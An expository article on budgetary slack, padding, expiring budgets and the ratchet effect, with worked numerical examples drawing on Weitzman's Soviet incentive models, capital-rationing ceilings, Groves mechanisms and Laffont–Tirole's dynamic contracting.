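# Budgetary slack, padding and the ratchet effect in resource allocation

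## How budgets, padding and ratcheting work

A budget limits what one part of an organization may spend over a period, usually a year. The word also covers targets for what that part must earn or produce. The allocator, such as a finance ministry, head office or central planner, sets the budget. The unit, such as a department, agency, factory or single manager, receives it and does the work. Units often know more about their own needs than allocators do, which leads to two problems. First, a unit can ask for more than it expects to need, which creates budgetary slack. Second, when the allocator uses this year's spending to set next year's budget, saving can shrink a unit's next budget, so the unit may spend money it has no real use for. Economists call that response the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

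Both problems start from private information, meaning what the unit knows about its needs or abilities and the allocator does not. The head of a hospital laboratory can predict to within a few percent how many test kits the lab will use next year. The hospital's finance office sees last year's invoices and what the head of the lab chooses to report. It cannot simply ignore the report, because it needs budgets for planning as well as for control. *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* (2025), a study of the fifty largest US cities, describes how budgeting collects knowledge from the people who have it, and how the finished budget then becomes the benchmark for judging them. Managers who expect to be judged against the budget have a reason to slant the information they report.

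### One department over two years

Suppose a department expects to need $100,000 next year. Head office does not know this and would believe any figure between $90,000 and $125,000. The department asks for $120,000 and gets it.

The year goes slightly worse than expected because a machine breaks. By the last month, the department has spent 105 and has 15 left. It can return the money, or it can replace chairs that would have lasted another two years, prepay a subscription and send people on a course.

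The answer depends on how head office sets the second-year budget. Suppose it moves the budget two-thirds of the way from its old level to actual spending. This share is the adjustment weight, λ. If the department spends its full 120, its next budget stays at 120. If it hands back 15, its next budget falls by 10, to 110.

At first the department loses only its cushion. If it still expects to need 100, a budget of 110 leaves 10 to spare. But a second year with two broken machines and a bill of 112 would leave it short, and the cushion keeps shrinking. If it spends 100 of the 110, the third budget falls to about 103. For head office the practice is working as intended, since it learns a little more about what the department needs from each year's accounts. But each thrifty year also raises the department's risk of running short in the next.

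An honest request for 100 at the start would also have had a drawback, because the broken machine would have put the department 5 over budget.

### Measuring slack

Slack in a cost budget is the requested cost minus the expected cost, so a unit that requests 120 and expects to spend 100 has slack of 20. Slack in an output target is the expected output minus the agreed target. A sales office that expects to sell 100 units and persuades its superiors to set a target of 80 also has slack of 20. Slack makes the unit's year easier in both cases, but it raises a cost budget and lowers an output target, so whether "a higher budget" helps the unit depends on which kind of budget a study examines.

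Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, describe both forms of slack and what the unit gets from each. Overstated costs bring in extra resources, which people can consume as perquisites or leisure. Understated targets bring higher performance pay or, again, leisure. The paper uses a definition from two other accounting researchers, Dunk and Nouri, in which slack is an intentional misestimate. A department that honestly expected to need 120 but needed only 100 made a bad forecast and had no slack in this sense, even though it ended the year with 20 unspent. Honest errors and padded requests look identical in the accounts, which is a large part of why slack is hard to measure outside a laboratory.

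Some writers measure slack from a different baseline. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* defines organizational slack as the resources allocated beyond the minimum that the task requires. If a tightly run department could do the same work for 90, slack is 30 when measured from that minimum, against 20 when measured from the department's own expectation. The extra 10 is waste that the department does not think of as padding. *Slack in public administration* also treats organizational slack and budgetary slack as separate concepts, and adds a third, the discretionary budget.

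### Padding, expiring money and protecting the next budget

People who complain about "use it or lose it" budgets tend to run together several things that have different causes and need different remedies.

Padding happens first. It means deliberately asking for more than the expected need, and it requires only private information. It does not depend on next year's budget, so a department that will close in twelve months still gains by asking for 120.

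The second behavior needs an expiring budget, meaning money that returns to the allocator if the unit has not spent it by a set date. On the last day of the year, the remaining 15 is worth nothing to the department unless it buys something, so even a purchase of little value is better than handing the money back. This is true even if next year's budget does not depend on this year's spending, and even for an honest department whose costs happened to be low that year. Rollover, which is permission to carry unspent money into the next period, removes this reason to spend.

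Departments spend to protect their next budget only if next year's allocation depends on this year's spending. Letting them roll over unspent money does not remove that link. A department that carries forward 15 from a budget of 120 has shown head office that 120 was too much, so it may get less new money. To remove the motive, the allocator has to base the budget on something other than past spending, such as the number of patients or pupils, or fix it for several years and keep to it.

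In the example, all these effects occur together. The request contains 20 of padding, the last 15 becomes worthless after December because it expires, and returning it would cost the department 10 because of the adjustment weight. An auditor who sees only a burst of December orders cannot tell whether the department feared losing this year's money or next year's, and most figures on year-end spending have the same limitation.

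Martin Weitzman, an economist then at MIT, separated the first of these motives from the last in his work on Soviet factories. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) calls padding the static problem, in which a manager tries to convince superiors that output is likely to be small in order to get an easy target. In the dynamic problem, the manager holds back actual output in the hope of a smaller quota next time. Weitzman analyzed a Soviet bonus reform that rewarded managers for choosing ambitious targets. In his model, the reform dealt with the static problem but only made the dynamic problem less acute.

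### Ratcheting and the ratchet effect

Ratcheting is the allocator's practice of moving the next budget or target toward past spending or performance. The ratchet effect is the unit's response, which is to overspend or hold back output to keep the next figure favorable. Writers use these terms inconsistently. Linz, in *Ratchet Effect*, an encyclopedia article on the Soviet economy, uses the term for the planners' practice of raising targets. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, call the superiors' practice "the ratchet". Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, use "ratchet effect" to mean that workers restrict output because they expect the firm to respond to high output with tougher requirements or lower pay.

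An allocator can ratchet targets without causing anyone to underperform, so evidence of the first does not establish the second. *The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that targets go up after a good year. It also found that managers who had done well saw their next target as less difficult, and on that ground it rejected the ratchet effect. A target can rise and still become easier to meet, as when a manager discovers that 120 is within reach and the target goes from 100 to 110.

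Ratcheting can also be asymmetric, meaning that budgets or targets move further in one direction than in the other after deviations of equal size. The study of US cities found this in revenue budgets. Revenue 1 percent above budget was associated with a 0.59 percent increase in the following year's budget, while revenue 1 percent below budget was associated with a cut of only 0.21 percent.

A factory produces too little and a department spends too much for the same reason. The allocator will use what it learns from a good year.

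| | Factory with an output target | Department with a cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| A good year | Produces 110 against a target of 100 | Spends 105 out of a budget of 120 |
| Ratcheting | The planner raises the next target | Head office lowers the next budget |
| Ratchet effect | The factory stops near 100 | The department spends the last 15 |
| Result | Output below capacity | Spending above need |

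In a footnote, Weitzman applies his model to costs by defining the performance measure as the negative of cost. His example is a firm that the US government hires to build a pilot breeder reactor. The firm knows the likely cost far better than the government does. If it must pay a share of any overrun but keeps a smaller share of any saving, it has a reason to misstate its first estimate.

According to Linz, a Soviet manager earned a bonus of 40 to 60 percent of monthly salary for meeting the plan, and more for beating it. But beating the plan raised the next target with no matching increase in materials, which put later bonuses at risk. So managers often both ordered more inputs than they needed and avoided exceeding the plan by much, even when they could. Some saved the spare materials for a harder year or traded them with other firms. Others produced more than the plan required but did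 not report the excess.

Weitzman notes that ratcheting may also tempt an enterprise to fail badly when a target is out of reach, because a large shortfall helps to bring the next target down. Keren, Miller and Thornton analysed the standard Soviet bonus scheme in *The Ratchet* and found that ratcheting typically, but not always, leads a manager to choose output below full capacity.

### Why allocators look back, and why units want slack

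Allocators keep ratcheting even if it invites this behavior. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning.

Allocators base budgets on past spending partly because setting a target from scratch is expensive. Weitzman pointed out in the earlier paper that it takes a team of expert assessors, and even then both sides argue over the result. Last year's spending is already in the accounts, and it helps predict what a department will need. A department that spent 105 this year will probably need about that much next year, and an allocator who ignored past results would keep funding past mistakes. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes a firm that installs new equipment. Neither the firm nor its workers know at first what a reasonable pace of work is, so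 it is efficient to adjust the standard as results come in, but workers who expect that adjustment have less reason to work hard now.

An allocator might try promising to ignore a department's savings when setting its later budgets. The promise is hardest to keep when it has worked, because the allocator can then see a large saving while other departments are asking for money. Abolishing targets doesn't solve the problem where units depend on one another, because somebody has to know in advance roughly what each unit will deliver.

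Unit managers want slack for reasons beyond perquisites and leisure. The main one is probably safety, since a cushion prevents overruns and the awkward questions they bring. Slack also makes a manager's job easier because there are fewer requests to refuse. A large budget brings status, a motive central to political economists' idea of the budget-maximizing bureaucrat. Spare money also pays for projects that the manager believes in but the allocator would never approve.

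Some slack also serves the organization. Church and colleagues treat slack as harmful in their experiments, but acknowledge that it may be necessary in some settings, for instance to let a unit react quickly when conditions are uncertain. A hospital with no spare capacity in its budget would struggle in an epidemic. An allocator who eliminates slack has therefore not necessarily done well.

### Where the ideas came from

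Factory workers understood ratcheting long before economists named it. Workplace studies from Mathewson in 1931 to Roy in 1952 documented "output restriction", in which workers deliberately worked more slowly than they could.

Soviet planning is the most elaborate case. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) drew on interviews with emigrants to describe managers who hoarded labor, materials and plant capacity as protection against tight plans and unreliable supplies. In *Improve Economic Management and Planning*, published in *Pravda*, Liberman (1962) objected that planners set each enterprise's plan from the level it had already attained, which made life easy for enterprises that worked poorly and strenuous for those that used their reserves. "Why strive for good work in these conditions?" he asked, when it was simpler to try to get a "good" plan. He wanted to replace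 yearly targets based on past performance with long-term profitability norms, so that enterprises need not fear the consequences of good work. Soviet policymakers lengthened the plan period to five years during perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s, but according to Linz, ratcheting survived because managers' bonuses still depended mainly on the annual targets.

In the United States, the idea of slack came from the study of large companies. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, each of whom must receive enough to stay. Organizational slack was the difference between the company's resources and the payments needed to keep the coalition together. This definition does not imply cheating, and Suzuki, writing on slack and innovation, considers it the most neutral available.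 Cyert and March thought slack steadied a firm because it could be cut in bad times before anyone left the coalition.

In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), a study of US federal budgeting, Aaron Wildavsky argued that the best guide to this year's budget is last year's. Agencies and legislators treat most existing spending as a "base" that nobody reopens and fight over the increments, which gives agencies a reason to defend their base. Wildavsky also observed that agencies pad their requests because they expect cuts, and reviewers cut because they expect padding, so an agency that submits an honest figure risks getting less than it needs.

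The formal theory came last. Weitzman (1980) modeled an enterprise that weighs higher rewards now against harder targets later, knowing in advance the rule by which its targets will be updated. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought that assumption unrealistic because planners seldom bind themselves to any rule. In their model, the planner learns from the firm's output and then sets whatever new terms look best, and the firm chooses its output knowing this. They expected some form of ratchet effect in any lasting relationship where one side knows more and the other learns over time, and gave taxation and delegation within a firm as examples.

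## Models of a single budget request

An allocator who pays whatever a unit asks for encourages padding, since the extra money comes from somebody else's budget. *Budget Games* (2025), a Government Finance Officers Association report on tactics for getting more money, calls padding "The Padding Play" and ranks it as the most common.

Private information alone does not produce padding. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* points out that if managers did not care how headquarters divided a resource, headquarters could simply ask them how productive the resource would be in each division, and they would have no reason to lie. The incentive to pad arises when units value their own spending more than anyone else's. Headquarters then cannot find the neediest units by offering extra funds to whoever wants them because, as Wagner, Miller and Zeckhauser (2006) put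 it in *Screening budgets*, all the units will jump at the offer.

The allocator therefore learns nothing from the requests, since the unit that needs 60 and the unit that needs 100 both ask for 100. To change this, the allocator can either limit how much funding a request brings in or pay the unit's manager for an accurate request.

### A funding ceiling

Suppose a project will bring the allocator 100 and cost between 60 and 100, with every figure in that range equally likely. Only the unit knows the true cost, and it keeps anything it receives above that as slack. An allocator who knew the cost would pay exactly that amount and always fund the project. Since the average cost is 80, the allocator would gain 20 on average.

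An allocator who doesn't know the cost and pays whatever the unit asks gains nothing. The unit always asks for 100, the project always goes ahead, and the whole average surplus of 20 becomes slack.

Suppose the allocator offers a fixed grant of 80, take it or leave it. The unit accepts if its cost is 80 or less, which happens half the time. The allocator gains 20 on each accepted project, or an average of 10 over all projects. The unit's slack on an accepted project is between 0 and 20, with an average of 10, or 5 over all projects. The other half of the projects cost between 80 and 100 and do not go ahead. They would have yielded an average surplus of 10, so the loss is 5 over all projects. The allocator's gain of 10, the unit's slack of 5 and the loss of 5 add up to the full-information surplus of 20.

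| Fixed grant | Share of projects funded | Allocator's average gain | Unit's average slack | Average surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25% | 7.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 80 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90 | 75% | 7.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A grant of 80 is the best the allocator can do here. Raising it by 1 would cost the allocator about 0.5 on average, because it already funds half of the projects and would pay 1 more for each. The higher grant would also fund projects that cost between 80 and 81. One project in forty falls in that range and yields the allocator a little under 20, so the average gain is also about 0.5 and the allocator ends up no better off.

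The allocator has to give every funded project the same amount, so a unit with costs of 62 gets the same 80 as a unit with costs of 79. If the grant rose with the reported cost, units would report whatever cost brought the largest grant. If the allocator paid 70 to units that reported a cost of 65 and 80 to units that reported 75, every unit with a cost of 65 would report 75. The allocator could also fund the more expensive projects only some of the time, by lottery, but in this example that does no better than the flat grant.

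The ceiling is best for the allocator, but not necessarily for the organization. With a grant of 80, the allocator and the unit together get 15 of a possible 20. If the allocator paid 100, they would get the full 20, but all of it would go to the unit. The larger budget is therefore better for the organization if a manager's perquisites are worth what they cost.

Antle and Eppen developed the theory behind this kind of ceiling in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (1985). They wanted to explain why companies tolerate slack yet turn down projects that would earn more than they cost, and why they often demand a return above the market rate of interest. In their model, a single sensible policy produces both slack and rationing, although the two look like opposite mistakes. In the example, the unit whose cost is 62 gets 18 too much, and the unit whose cost is 85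 gets nothing. The allocator in effect demands a return of 25 percent on its 80, although any project that cost less than 100 would have been worth funding.

In their model, as Baiman, Heinle and Saouma describe it in *Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack*, everyone knows what the project costs but only the manager knows its rate of return. The manager therefore understates the return instead of overstating the cost, as in the example. The remedy is still one budget for all funded projects and one required return above the cost of capital.

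*Selection from Many Investments with Managerial Private Information* (Antle, Bogetoft and Stark, 1999) extends the idea to a choice among several projects, of which the owner can pick only one. The owner sets a cost target for each project, picks the project whose reported cost is furthest below its target, and pays the target. Suppose the targets are 80 and 50, and the manager reports costs of 70 and 45. The owner picks the first project and pays 80. The manager would have picked it too, since it leaves 10 to spare rather than 5.

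#### What the ceiling assumes

The ceiling works only if the allocator sticks to it. Suppose the unit turns down 80 and says that the project will cost 85. The allocator could still gain 15 by paying 85, so it will be tempted to make a second offer. But a unit that expects a second offer will turn down the first one even if its cost is only 65. The allocator will also be tempted to cut the budget from 80 to 65 if the unit admits that its cost is 65.

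Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, in *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design*, doubt that many firms make such commitments. A manager may know that money will be short, but a firm is unlikely to specify when it hires someone how it will ration funds at every future date. In their model, the budget office sets its terms only after the manager has found a project. A manager who spends months looking for a cheaper way of doing something then gains nothing if the office learns the cost and pays exactly that. The manager foresees this and does not look very hard. The office can therefore do better with late accounts that lack detail, which stop it from removing the slack that rewards the search. This is a real objection to treating all slack as a loss, but it applies only where the manager's own effort uncovers the project.

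The case for rationing also depends on how managers' effort combines with capital. *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* models managers whose effort contributes to output along with the capital they receive. Some rationing is still optimal if effort can substitute for capital, but it is no longer the only rational outcome if the two reinforce each other.

The example also assumes a risk-neutral allocator, one that cares only about averages. The unit's attitude to risk makes no difference as long as it knows its cost exactly. A unit with only an estimate might refuse 80 for a project it expected to cost 78, for fear of an overrun.

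Finally, these models cover only one request. A unit that accepts a budget of 80 reveals that its cost is at most 80, and an allocator who funds the unit again next year will want to use that information.

An allocator has more ways to discourage padding when a project runs in stages. Baiman and colleagues study a research project that the firm can abandon halfway, where the manager enjoys the slack only if the project continues. A manager who pads the budget to get a lavish office, for example, has little use for it after the project closes. The firm can therefore make a modest first request more attractive by promising a better chance of continuation. It still rejects some profitable projects at the start. Later, depending on what the manager first reported, it continues some projects that have become unprofitable and drops others that would have been profitable. This scheme relies on commitment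 even more than the simple ceiling does, because the firm must keep its promise to continue a project even when doing so loses money.

#### Offering a choice of budgets

A flat grant gives productive and unproductive units the same amount. Wagner and colleagues show that an allocator can do better if units also differ in what they want to spend the money on. In their basic model, all units get equal results from spending on staff, but some get much more from materials than others.

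Suppose every unit has 50 for staff and 50 for materials, and the allocator offers an alternative of 40 for staff and 65 for materials. A unit that uses materials well may accept, since it gives up 10 for staff and gains 15 for materials. A unit that gets little out of materials may prefer to keep the original budget, even though it is smaller. The allocator has then put more money where it does more good without relying on any unit's request. The drawback is that the productive unit's larger budget is skewed toward materials. The method also fails if units differ only in how much money they want.

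### Paying for an accurate target

A ceiling does not change the manager's pay. The Soviet reform that Weitzman analyzed worked through pay instead. Under the reform, which began in 1971 and was compulsory for every enterprise, planners first proposed a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise could then choose a higher or lower target, and the bonus rose or fell by β for each unit of difference. At the end of the year the enterprise gained α for each unit it produced above its chosen target, or lost γ for each unit below:

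- Output at or above target: bonus = fixed amount + β × target + α × (output − target)
- Output below target: bonus = fixed amount + β × target − γ × (target − output)

The scheme works only if α < β < γ. With α = 1, β = 2, γ = 3 and the fixed amount left out, an enterprise that knows it will produce 100 earns 200 if it sets its target at 100. If it sets the target at 90, it earns 180 plus 10 for the surplus, or 190. If it sets the target at 110, it earns 220 minus 30 for the shortfall, also 190. Understating the target earns less because a unit of output is worth more within the target than as surplus. Overstating it earns less because the penalty for each missing unit is larger than the amount earned by adding that unit to the target.

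Few managers know their output exactly. Suppose the enterprise is risk-neutral and considers raising its target by one unit. If output turns out to be above the target, the enterprise gains β for the extra promise and loses the α it would have earned for a surprise unit, a net gain of β − α. If output turns out to be below the target, it gains β and loses γ, a net loss of γ − β. Call the probability of missing the target p. Raising the target pays as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so the enterprise stops where the two are equal:

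(1 − p) × (β − α) = p × (γ − β)

Solving for p gives

p = (β − α) / (γ − α)

The enterprise picks the target that it will miss with exactly this probability.

Suppose output is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120, and the rates are α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 5. Then p = 1/4, and the enterprise chooses a target of 90, which it will fall short of one time in four. Its expected bonus is 185. With a target of 80 or 100, the expected bonus would be 180, so misstating the target by 10 in either direction reduces it by less than 3 percent.

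The name "truth-inducing pay scheme" can mislead, because a unit that does exactly what the scheme rewards may still show budgetary slack. This enterprise expects to produce 100 and sets a target of 90, which is 10 of slack by the usual measure. The allocator can still interpret the target, because it knows from the rates it set that the enterprise has a one-in-four chance of falling short. With γ = 3, p would be 1/2 and the enterprise would choose its median output, the level it is as likely to exceed as to miss. The median equals the expected output here, but the two would differ if output could fall much further in a bad year than it could rise in a good one. The Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30 percent above β and α at least 30 percent below it, and an enterprise with exactly those margins would choose its median. The derivation assumes only that the unit maximizes its expected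 reward, so it could apply to an AI model trained to state its own budget as well as to a factory manager.

Weitzman argues that the rate β should reflect the value to the economy of a unit of output that others can plan on, α the value of an unexpected unit, and γ the damage from an unexpected shortfall. For raw materials and basic components, γ should be high because one missing delivery can stop many factories. Weitzman saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analyzed how to set the rates, and noted sporadic reports of enterprises having trouble understanding the procedure.

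#### What the pay scheme assumes

A risk-averse manager will choose a lower target than the formula gives. In the example with γ = 5, the allocator could then conclude only that the enterprise has at least a 75 percent chance of meeting its target, and could not tell whether the target was low because the manager was cautious or because the factory was weak.

The derivation also assumes that output depends only on luck. If the enterprise can make up a shortfall through extra effort, at a cost below γ per unit, it will do so instead of paying the penalty. The cost of effort then replaces γ in the formula. If effort costs the equivalent of 3 per unit, the enterprise in the example raises its target from 90 to 100 and makes sure to meet it, which makes the target more useful for planning.

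The assumption that the manager cares only about the bonus is more troubling. Suppose that, under a cost budget, the head of the department that expects to need $100,000 earns a bonus of 2 cents for each dollar taken off the request and 1 cent for each dollar left unspent, and loses 3 cents for each dollar overspent. Asking for $120,000 instead of $100,000 reduces the bonus by $400. If the department still spends only $100,000, the head regains $200, so padding lowers the bonus by $200 overall. But the head could also spend the extra $20,000, and would gain from padding if new chairs, an easier year and a safety margin were worth more than $400 to them.

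In the example of the ceiling, a dollar of slack was worth a full dollar to the unit, so the allocator would have to pay a dollar of bonus for every dollar the unit took off its request. The grant and the bonus would then add up to the same total whatever cost the unit reported, which is equivalent to the flat grant. The pay scheme is cheap only where managers value a dollar of slack at much less than a dollar.

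The scheme also works only if the allocator keeps the rates fixed and does not use one year's target to justify a harder one the next. Soviet planners meant to fix each year's figures at the start of a five-year plan, but they had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. Weitzman left such considerations out of the formal analysis and assumed that the enterprise acts as if only the present period matters. If next year's target starts from this year's, a candid target now makes later bonuses harder to earn, and the formula does not account for that.

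### When units compete for the same money

The enterprise in Weitzman's model does not compete with others for resources. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, note that schemes of this type no longer reward truthful reporting when several divisions want the same resources. A division's report then affects how much it receives as well as how headquarters will judge it.

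In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), the economist Theodore Groves looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of a conglomerate to send accurate information to its head. *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) applied the approach to companies with several divisions. Under this approach, headquarters acts as if every report were true. It judges each manager on the division's own profit and, if the division's report changed the decision, subtracts the loss that the other divisions report as a result.

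Suppose two divisions want the same machine, which would add 50 to the northern division's profit and 40 to the southern division's. If both managers tell the truth, the northern division gets the machine and is charged 40, the value the southern manager reported, so the northern manager scores 10. If the southern manager claims 60 instead, the southern division gets the machine, earns 40 with it and is charged 50, so its manager scores −10 rather than the 0 that telling the truth would have earned. A manager's report affects who gets the machine but not how much the manager's own division would be charged for it, so honesty is best whatever the other manager reports.

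Both managers can still gain by cooperating. If the southern manager agrees to report that the machine is worth nothing to the division, the northern manager's charge disappears and the northern manager's score rises from 10 to 50. The southern manager still scores 0 but can ask for the favor back next time. Arnold and colleagues used a version in which each manager's pay depends on the division's own actual profit plus the other division's reported profit, so the temptation is to overstate. In one of their cases, two managers with equally productive divisions earn 8.4 points each if both tell the truth and 10.2 each if both exaggerate as much as they can. In theory the agreement should collapse, because a manager who tells the truth while the other exaggerates gets 10.8. In their experiment, however, pairs who could chat anonymously kept colluding.

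Simple profit sharing, where each manager gets a share of the whole company's profit, is less vulnerable to this because managers gain nothing by inflating each other's figures. But it gives them a weaker reason to be honest. In *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, managers who do not mind effort do best by telling the truth under the Groves scheme whatever others do, while under profit sharing they do best by telling the truth if the others do too. If one manager exaggerates under profit sharing, the other has to exaggerate by the same amount to keep the division of resources right. When effort is costly to managers, truth is generally not the best choice under profit sharing even if the others are truthful.

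Groves and Loeb also assumed that managers know their own divisions perfectly and do not shirk. Arnold and colleagues write that companies do not appear to use the mechanism to pay their managers, and they think collusion is part of the reason.

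## Models of budgets that follow past use

Most units request money every year, and each time the allocator has seen a little more of their past spending. Saving money can reduce a unit's later budgets whether the allocator follows an announced rule or sets each budget at its discretion, but under an announced rule the unit can calculate the reduction.

### An announced updating rule

Weitzman's 1980 model describes an enterprise with an output target. Take a factory whose manager earns a bonus for each unit above the target and loses the same amount for each unit below it. The planner then moves the target part of the way toward the latest result:

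next target = this target + λ × (this year's output − this target)

The planner may also add a fixed amount each year for expected growth, which raises the targets but does not affect the argument. If λ is 0.5, a factory that produces 110 units against a target of 100 gets a target of 105 next year. The manager earns a bonus on the 10 extra units, but then has to produce 105 units instead of 100 to meet the target.

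With a budget in place of the target and spending in place of output, the rule becomes

next budget = (1 − λ) × this budget + λ × this year's spending

Head office used this rule in the example of the department, with λ at two-thirds.

Suppose the department spends one dollar more this year than it otherwise would, and its spending in later years stays the same. Next year's budget is then higher by λ. The budget after that keeps a share 1 − λ of the increase, so it is higher by λ(1 − λ). The one after that is higher by λ(1 − λ)², and so on. A dollar of budget next year is worth δ to the department today, and a dollar the year after is worth δ². Altogether, the extra dollar of spending brings in

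δλ + δ²λ(1 − λ) + δ³λ(1 − λ)² + …

Each term is δ(1 − λ) times the one before it. The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus that ratio, which gives

λδ / (1 − δ(1 − λ))

Multiplying this by the value the department puts on a dollar of budget gives the department's gain in later years from spending one more dollar now.

If λ is 0.5, the extra dollar adds 50 cents to the next budget, 25 cents to the one after and 12.5 cents to the third. These increases are worth 45 cents, 20 cents and 9 cents today to a department with a δ of 0.9, and the whole series is worth about 82 cents. The total falls to about 33 cents if δ is 0.5, and to zero if δ is 0, because the department then does not care about future budgets.

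This matters most for money that the department would otherwise return. The department gains nothing by returning a dollar in December, but spending it on something useless still brings in 82 cents of later budget. The department would gain from the purchase even if ordering and storing the item caused it 50 cents' worth of trouble.

Paying managers to save gives them a weaker incentive than the stated rate. Suppose that each year head office pays the department's manager 10 cents for every dollar left unspent. Returning a dollar earns the manager 10 cents now, but it also lowers later budgets by 82 cents in today's terms. That reduces the savings the manager can claim in those years and costs the manager 8.2 cents, so the true reward is 1.8 cents. The factory manager's bonus is likewise worth only (1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − λ)) of its stated value, or about 18 percent at these figures.

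Holding later spending fixed is right for a manager who earns money on the gap between budget and spending, but few departments work that way. A department that returns money every year gains nothing from a bigger budget, so it would lose little from a cut unless it might one day run short. Much more is at stake for a department that always spends everything it receives. If it spends one extra dollar, its next budget rises by λ. It spends that increase too, so every later budget is also higher by λ. With λ at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, those increases are worth $4.50.

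The incentive also depends on how often the allocator resets the budget. A discount factor of 0.9 per year is about 0.991 per month. If head office applied the same rule every month, the extra dollar would bring back 98 cents, and the reward for saving would almost disappear.

An allocator who worries about this might choose a smaller λ, but budgets then respond more slowly when needs really change. The last column of the table assumes that the unit spends only what it needs.

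| λ | Later gain from an extra dollar, δ = 0.9 | Later gain from an extra dollar, δ = 0.5 | Share of a lasting change in need that reaches the budget within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.47 | $0.09 | 27% |
| 0.25 | $0.69 | $0.20 | 58% |
| 0.5 | $0.82 | $0.33 | 88% |
| 1 | $0.90 | $0.50 | 100% |

For a patient unit, moving λ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the gain from wasteful spending by less than half, because the budget increases that follow the waste are smaller but last longer. The same change reduces the share of real changes that gets through in three years from 88 percent to 27 percent. A unit that did not discount the future would recover every dollar it wasted at any λ above zero.

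Leaving the previous budget out of the calculation helps more. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a simpler model, based on Weitzman's, in which a salesperson's extra sale raises only the next period's goal. The commission then loses a share λδ of its value, or 45 percent at the figures above instead of 82 percent. A hospital could do something similar by setting a department's budget from its latest spending and number of patients, without using its previous budget.

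### When the allocator cannot promise

Allocators have trouble keeping to the budget rules they announce. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, give several reasons. One administration cannot bind the next. Contracts are expensive to write, and nobody can describe next year's new tasks and technologies in advance, so somebody must have discretion over them. That person can then use whatever the unit has revealed in the meantime. They mention electric utilities, which often lose the benefit of a cost reduction when the regulator next reviews their prices, and garment workers at Levi's, who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

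Suppose the allocator makes no promises about future budgets, and a unit needs either 60 or 100 in each of two years. The need is the same in both years, the two figures are equally likely, and only the unit knows which it is. The work is important enough that the allocator would rather give every unit 100 than leave the high-need ones short. A low-need unit with 40 to spare can spend it on things worth 20 to it. Units may drop out after the first year, as contractors can.

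If a low-need unit spends only 60 in the first year, the allocator learns its need and gives it 60 in the second. If it spends 100, the allocator cannot tell it from a high-need unit and gives it 100 again. Spending everything gains the unit 20 in the first year and another 20 in the second, and at a δ of 0.9 the second gain is worth 18 in the first year. The unit therefore spends everything, and would do so even if the extra purchases in the first year were useless, because it would still gain the 18.

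The allocator could offer a reward to any unit that spends only 60. A reward of 20 would be enough if there were only one year, but with two years the low-need unit also gives up the 18, so the reward has to be 38. The allocator might be willing to pay that to save 40 a year. But suppose a high-need unit could get through one year on 60 by postponing repairs and working unpaid overtime, at a cost to itself of 30. It would turn down a reward of 20 but accept one of 38, then drop out before the second year. No first-year reward separates the two types, because it would have to be at least 38 to persuade low-need units and at most 30 to keep out high-need units.

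A credible promise by the allocator to pay 20 in each year would solve the problem. A low-need unit would do as well by being honest as by hiding its need, and a high-need unit would lose 10 a year by imitating it. But once the unit has revealed in the first year that it needs only 60, the allocator can save 20 by canceling the second payment. A unit that expects this will hide its need in the first year.

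Freixas and colleagues model a similar problem with a planner and a factory that is either productive or unproductive. In each of two periods, the planner sets a quota and a bonus for each unit of output above it. The planner finds it costly to hand over money, so in a single period it keeps the bonus below the level it would choose if it knew how productive the factory was. A higher bonus would raise output but also leave a productive factory with more profit. The planner sets a more generous bonus when it thinks the factory is more likely to be unproductive, so a productive factory has a reason to produce little in the first period.

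In their model, the factory sometimes hides its productivity and sometimes reveals it. To get the factory to reveal it, the planner may have to offer first-period terms that would be a mistake in a one-period setting. They expect the first-period bonus to be higher than the best one-period bonus, for the same reason that the reward in the example rose from 20 to 38. So the ratchet effect can be costly even where nobody visibly holds back, because the allocator has had to offer a larger reward to get honest information.

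#### Why small lies are hard to prevent

A unit in the example can only lie by 40. Laffont and Tirole studied firms whose costs can fall anywhere within a range, which makes small lies possible. A firm carries out one project in each of two periods. The project's cost depends on the firm's efficiency and its manager's effort to reduce it. The regulator sees only the final cost, which it reimburses along with an additional payment to the manager. After the first period, the regulator uses what it has learned to set new terms, which the firm can refuse. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period payment scheme, however generous, leads every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

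To see why, suppose that a scheme did reveal each firm's efficiency exactly. The regulator would then leave the firm no profit in the second period. Now suppose a firm whose underlying cost is 70 behaves like one whose cost is 71. If 70 was its best choice in the first period, this small change loses it very little, perhaps 0.1, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. In the second period, though, the regulator thinks the firm's cost is 71, so the firm can meet the terms with one unit less effort. At a δ of 0.9, that is worth about 0.9 today.

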